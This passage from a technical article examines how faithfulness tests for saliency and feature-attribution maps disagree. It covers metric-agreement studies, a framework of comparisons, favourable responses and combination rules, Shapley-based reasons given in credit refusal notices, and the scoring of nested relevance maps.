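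Guided backpropagation also scored nearly perfectly on DiFull, although its maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights in their 2018 study. A method can therefore pass by following the network's connections, however it distributes relevance inside the right cell. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the true relevance within that cell is unknown. If a nested explanation had the four cells as its coarsest regions, DiFull would test only that level.

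### Boxes and masks

Many papers instead compare relevance maps with boxes or outlines that people drew around objects. These annotations are easy to use and need no special data, but they don't show what the model used.

In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise three types of brain tumour on MRI scans. It was about equally accurate on gliomas and meningiomas. To score a relevance map, they divided the share of relevance inside the tumour's outline by the share of the image that the tumour covers, so a uniform map scores 1. Their own method had a median score of 4.20 for meningiomas and 1.73 for gliomas, although the two types cover similar areas.

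Meningiomas have sharp edges, while gliomas spread into the surrounding tissue and cause swelling outside the outline. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the network may use the swelling, in which case a faithful map would get a low score. But the maps for gliomas may just be worse, and the outlines can't show which explanation is right.

A high score can be just as misleading. LayerCAM's most relevant point fell inside the tumour in 31% of the scans, more often than for any other existing method in the comparison, but its maps depended little on the classifier's weights. Tumours stand out in many scans, so a method can find them without showing how the network tells one type from another.

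To find out whether the network uses the swelling, a researcher would have to change the swelling in a scan without changing the tumour, and see whether the network's answer changes.

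## Why do faithfulness tests disagree, and how can one choose among them?

Researchers can't check a faithfulness measure against the truth on an ordinary trained model, but they can check whether different measures agree. If all the measures ranked maps in the same order, it would hardly matter which one a paper reported.

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* with tools from psychometrics, which studies how reliable psychological tests are. They treated each image as an examiner who ranks the relevance methods, and measured how well the rankings agreed across images. They used a small network with 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and all 10,000 test images. The maps came from gradients, gradient × input, SHAP, deep Taylor decomposition (a relative of LRP), and an edge detector as a control.

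Their measure of agreement was Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random. For complete rankings like these, it is close to the average rank correlation between two images. If one image ranks four methods A, B, C, D and another ranks them C, A, B, D, the correlation is 0.4. Researchers often call alpha values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, for AOPC after 100 pixels, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector.

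Some of this inconsistency may reflect real differences in faithfulness. A method could be more faithful on frogs than on ships, and the scores did differ between classes. Either way, an average over 10,000 images is a poor guide to which map is best for a particular image.

The order of removal mattered even more. The ranking of methods reversed when the tester removed the least relevant pixels first instead of the most relevant, although one would expect the same methods to win either way. When the average colour replaced the removed pixels, gradient × input ranked first in one order and last in the other. The edge detector, which never runs the network, was one of the two best methods when the least relevant pixels were removed first.

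Tomsett and colleagues suggest two causes. First, an edge detector gives low relevance to large patches of even colour, and painting these over with the average colour removes little information. Second, SHAP and gradient × input produce negative scores, so their "least relevant" pixels are the strongest evidence against the class. Removing such pixels should raise the probability, but the network was already almost certain about 59% of the images, so the probability could hardly rise. On the 1,600 images where the network was less certain, both methods beat a random order.

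### Agreement across images or across methods

*Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to 14 measures, 17 relevance methods and eight datasets, with 256 correctly classified images from each dataset. Most measures correlated weakly with one another, but versions of the same measure with different fills correlated well. On ImageNet, deletion scores with the average colour and with blurred pixels had a rank correlation of 0.87. Gevaert and colleagues conclude that such versions mostly give the same information.

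Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, in *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, came to nearly the opposite view. They also compared 14 measures, six of them meant to measure faithfulness, on nine relevance methods and three dummy maps: random numbers, an edge detector and a bright spot in the centre. They used 2,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The correlation between two versions of pixel flipping with different fills could drop below 0.2, so they recommend testing with several fills.

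Both findings can be right, because the two groups computed different correlations. Gevaert and colleagues took one relevance method at a time and compared its scores across images. Stassin and colleagues averaged over the images first and then compared the methods. These invented scores show how far the results can diverge:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure 1, map A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
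| Measure 1, map B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Measure 2, map A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Measure 2, map B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

For each map, the two measures correlate perfectly across the images, yet they rank the two maps in opposite orders on every image. High correlations across images may only mean that the classifier's confidence drops easily on some images, whatever the tester does to them. Choosing between A and B requires knowing whether the measures rank the maps the same way.

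The same problem affects a shortcut that Gevaert and colleagues recommend. They found strong negative correlations between the results of removing the most relevant features first and removing the least relevant first, and suggest computing only one of the two. On CIFAR-10, Tomsett and colleagues would have ranked a different method first depending on which test they kept.

Stassin and colleagues found no two faithfulness measures that correlated significantly on all three combinations of network and dataset. This is weaker evidence of disagreement than it sounds, because with only 12 methods to rank, even a correlation of 0.4 isn't significant at the usual threshold. The results for the dummy maps are more worrying, because no faithfulness measure ranked all three of them low every time, and one measure ranked the bright spot first or last depending on the dataset.

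Selectivity, which removes square patches instead of single pixels, ranked the methods in much the same order with all four fills (correlations above 0.85). This result comes from one network, ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but it suggests that larger units make a test less sensitive to the fill, which is encouraging for region maps.

Gevaert and colleagues propose a pilot study for choosing measures. In their example, they ran every measure on 64 ImageNet images, discarded those with an alpha below 0.3, and then dropped measures that largely duplicated others. The pilot takes little compute and removes very noisy measures. But alpha is high for any consistent ranking, right or wrong, so a measure that always ranked the methods alphabetically would have an alpha of 1.

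Their results also support running the pilot on one's own data. DeepSHAP, a slower method built on DeepLIFT, scored better than DeepLIFT on roughly 60–80% of ImageNet images by most measures, but worse on most MNIST images.

### Settings that change the winner

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, looked at what a researcher could do on purpose. They took a removal test and varied three settings within the range that published papers use: how many pixels to replace at each step, what to replace them with, and whether to normalise the map first. That gives 18 combinations. These are their scores on MNIST when only the replacement changes (lower is better):

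| Method | Random noise | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Gradient | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

LRP moves from last place to first. On a set of chest X-rays, Wickstrøm and colleagues could make any of the three methods rank first by choosing suitable settings, but on ImageNet the gradient stayed ahead in every comparison they report.

They also report large improvements for single methods, such as a fall from 25.20 to 7.86 for LRP on MNIST. These are less impressive, because some of the difference probably comes only from a change of units. In one of their altered settings, all three MNIST scores are about 48% of the originals, and in another they are a little over twice the originals, as one would expect if the score sums the model's outputs over half or twice as many steps. The ranking is the same in both cases.

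As a remedy, they rank the methods under every combination of settings and average the ranks. This makes it hard to pick a convenient setting, although someone still has to decide which settings to include. Averaged over all four datasets, LRP scored 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and the gradient 0.41. A method that always came second would score 0.33. The standard deviations were between 0.14 and 0.31, so LRP's lead over KernelSHAP means very little.

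Sarpong and Commey recommend using several measures and reporting where they disagree. This is more honest than reporting only one, but readers still have to decide how to interpret the disagreement.

### Three choices behind every test

Shanklin and colleagues offer a way to do that. They show that a test of faithfulness involves three choices:

1. **Comparisons.** Which altered inputs does the tester compare with the original?
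2. **Favourable response.** What should the model's output do if the explanation is right?
3. **Combination.** How do the results of the comparisons become one number?

They rewrite eight existing criteria in this form and show that each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does. The criteria fall into three families:

| Family | Comparisons | Favourable response | Criteria |
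|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Change various sets of features | The score changes as the relevance predicts | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Dependence | Change the most relevant features | The score falls or changes a lot | Comprehensiveness, AOPC, PGI |
| Retained support | Keep the most relevant features and remove or change the rest | The score is high or stays steady | Sufficiency, insertion, PGU |

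PGI and PGU (prediction gap on important and unimportant features) add noise to the features instead of removing them. Seven of the criteria average the comparisons, while faithfulness correlation uses a correlation.

Small differences between tests in the same family can matter too. AOPC counts only falls in the score as favourable, while PGI counts any change. In the toy classifier from the beginning, the lower left contributed −2, so removing it raises the score by 2. If a map ranks that region highly, the rise counts against the map under AOPC but in its favour under PGI.

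The scheme covers only tests that leave the model unchanged and measure its outputs. It excludes retraining tests such as ROAR and tests that randomise the model's weights.

### One model, three winners

Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same maps in opposite orders. Their proof uses a model with four features, here called A to D. The model's score depends on which features are present:

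| Features present | Score |
|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 20 |
| B, C, D | 8 |
| A, C, D | 17 |
| A, B, D | 18 |
| A, B, C | 19 |
| A, B | 1 |
| A, D | 5 |
| B, C | 7 |
| C, D | 6 |

Removing feature A alone lowers the score by 12, and removing B, C or D alone lowers it by 3, 2 or 1, respectively. We compare three maps using three criteria. Infidelity removes one feature at a time, and the other two criteria use each map's top two features.

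| Map (A, B, C, D) | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A, B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B, C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C, D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

A different map scores best on each criterion. The map in the top row exactly predicts the effect of removing each feature on its own, yet it ranks last on the other two criteria. A and B alone give a score of only 1, so they are far from sufficient. Removing C and D leaves only A and B, which is why the bottom map scores best on comprehensiveness.

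Either map can be the right choice, depending on what the tester wants. A tester who wants the score to fall after removing two features will prefer the bottom map, and one who wants to know what each feature does on its own will prefer the top one.

### Noise, rival concepts or an unfinished definition

Such disagreements can be read in at least three ways. The measures could be noisy readings of one quantity, or they could express rival concepts of faithfulness. Shanklin and colleagues defend a third reading, in which faithfulness is one requirement that nobody has finished specifying. Everyone agrees that an explanation should make an accurate claim about the model's behaviour, but a list of relevance scores doesn't determine what that claim is. It could be "the model's score will drop by this much", "these features matter most" or "these features are enough".

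Better measurement reduces some of the disagreement among the measures, but noise doesn't explain all of it. Gevaert and colleagues repeated one correlation test 100 times on the same images and found that its results became much steadier on large photographs when they removed random segments instead of random pixels. In the four-feature example, we know all the relevant outputs exactly, so there is no noise, yet the three criteria still disagree.

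Shanklin and colleagues also argue against the noise reading by pointing out that their rewritten criteria define different quantities exactly. This is less convincing, because different quantities can indicate the same thing, as the height of a mercury column and the resistance of a wire can both indicate temperature. The four-feature example is better evidence, because nothing more we could learn about that model would show which of the three maps is faithful. We would first have to decide what the maps are supposed to represent.

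People with rival concepts of faithfulness would disagree about which facts count as evidence. One researcher might require that the model's internal computation run through the features an explanation names, while another might be satisfied if removing those features changes the output. Shanklin and colleagues find no such dispute among their eight criteria, all of which are based on the model's outputs. But they included only criteria of that kind, so the agreement is partly a result of their selection. Anthropic's researchers, who warned that a matching output doesn't guarantee matching mechanisms, were applying a stricter standard than any of the eight. The unfinished-definition reading therefore fits removal tests well but may not cover everything that people call faithfulness.

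Averaging test scores makes sense when the settings are meant to measure the same thing, such as different random draws of noise. It makes less sense when they measure different things, as sufficiency and comprehensiveness do, because the average then describes neither.

Shanklin and colleagues leave open whether the fill is part of the claim being tested or only a means of testing it. The answer depends on the claim. If the claim is that the score would fall if a region carried no information, then black, blur and noise are imperfect ways to remove the information, and one can ask which does it best. If the claim is about the difference between an input and a particular alternative, the fill defines that alternative and is part of the claim.

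### Reasons for refusing a loan

US credit law is one such case. It requires lenders to give their principal reasons for refusing a loan. The official interpretation of Regulation B, which implements the law, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason, but doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender also doesn't have to use any particular method to choose the reasons.

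The notices are meant to make discrimination harder by requiring lenders to state their reasons, and to show applicants where they fell short so that they can improve their record or correct errors in it.

Nair, Feng and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022):

1. Group related features into factors that a notice could name, such as credit history.
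2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
3. Take the difference between the applicant's score and the reference's score, and divide it among the factors with Shapley values. The score here is the log-odds of default, so a higher score is worse for the applicant.
4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite this procedure as a variant of faithfulness correlation. The tester replaces the applicant's values for random groups of factors with the reference's values. A notice scores well if the log-odds tend to fall further when more of the factors listed in it are replaced. With suitable weights on the groups, this score ranks all notices of a given length exactly as the Shapley values do. The procedure's own notice therefore always gets the top score, so the score is not an independent check on the procedure. The rewriting does show which choices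 the bank has to defend.

The explanation of a decision depends on the reference used for comparison. Suppose a model's log-odds of refusing credit rise by 0.05 for each percentage point of available credit in use and by 1 for each late payment. It refuses an applicant who uses 80% of the available credit and has made three late payments. Compared with a borderline approved applicant who uses 60% and has never paid late, credit use contributes 1 and late payments contribute 3. Compared with an excellent applicant who uses 10% and has also never paid late, credit use contributes 3.5 and late payments contribute 3. The main reason for the refusal changes from late payments to credit use, although the model and the application are the same.

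Shanklin and colleagues argue that a reference close to the borderline better suits this setting. The notice explains why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it, so applicants need to know where they fell short of the standard for approval. An excellent profile far exceeds that standard. One of the two example methods in the official interpretation also compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. Nair and colleagues allow such a reference, but their example uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each feature.

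The setting doesn't determine how to treat factors that act together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use add 4 to the log-odds only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
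| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it, even though correcting it would help more than fixing either listed factor.

Ranking factors by the fall that results from changing each one alone would solve this case but fail in another. If the penalty of 4 applied whenever either factor was bad, changing only one of two bad factors would leave the penalty in place, and neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't propose a replacement for Shapley values, but they conclude that a lender who uses them still has to explain why dividing joint effects is the right way to choose the reasons given to an applicant.

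Lenders also need to justify how they group features. If the bank treated credit history and credit use as one factor, its Shapley value would be 4, making it the first reason in the notice. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that a large share for a group such as revolving credit doesn't show whether the problem was high use, a high balance or a low limit. It also warns that a group's Shapley value generally differs from the sum of its members' values, so lenders can't get it by adding up the output of standard software. In the earlier three-region example, regions a and b have Shapley values of 1/6 each, but 1/2 when treated as one region.

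### The three choices for a nested map

A nested map assigns relevance at several levels, and different levels may need different tests. For example, a nested map for the horse classifier that needs only half of the head might give the head a relevance of 0.8 and each half 0.4.

| Claim about a region | Whole head | Left half |
|---|---|---|
| Its relevance equals the fall when it is missing | True (0.8) | False (0.4 predicted, 0 measured) |
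| The classifier depends on it | True | False |
| It is enough on its own | True | True |

The map leads from the head down to its left half, which is enough for the classifier to give its answer but which the classifier doesn't need. A retained-support test is right for someone looking for the smallest piece of evidence that supports the answer, and the left half passes it. A developer who wants to stop the classifier from using the head needs a dependence test.

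Comparisons should also remove regions of the same size. In the preprint of their benchmark study, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) explain that a map highlighting the few pixels that most disturb a network can score well when the tester removes pixels but poorly when the tester removes whole segments. A map that highlights the right areas may show the reverse pattern. In their experiments, methods with coarse maps, such as Grad-CAM and LIME, tended to do well on different measures from methods with fine maps, such as DeepLIFT.

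When a test changes latent factors, the size of the change has to match what the map is meant to explain. If the map explains how a face differs from an average one, the test should move each factor to its average rather than change it slightly.

A plain average over all regions is a poor way to combine scores across levels. The finest level has the most regions, so it would dominate the average, which could look good even if the map were wrong about the few large regions that a reader looks at first. This is another reason to score each level separately.
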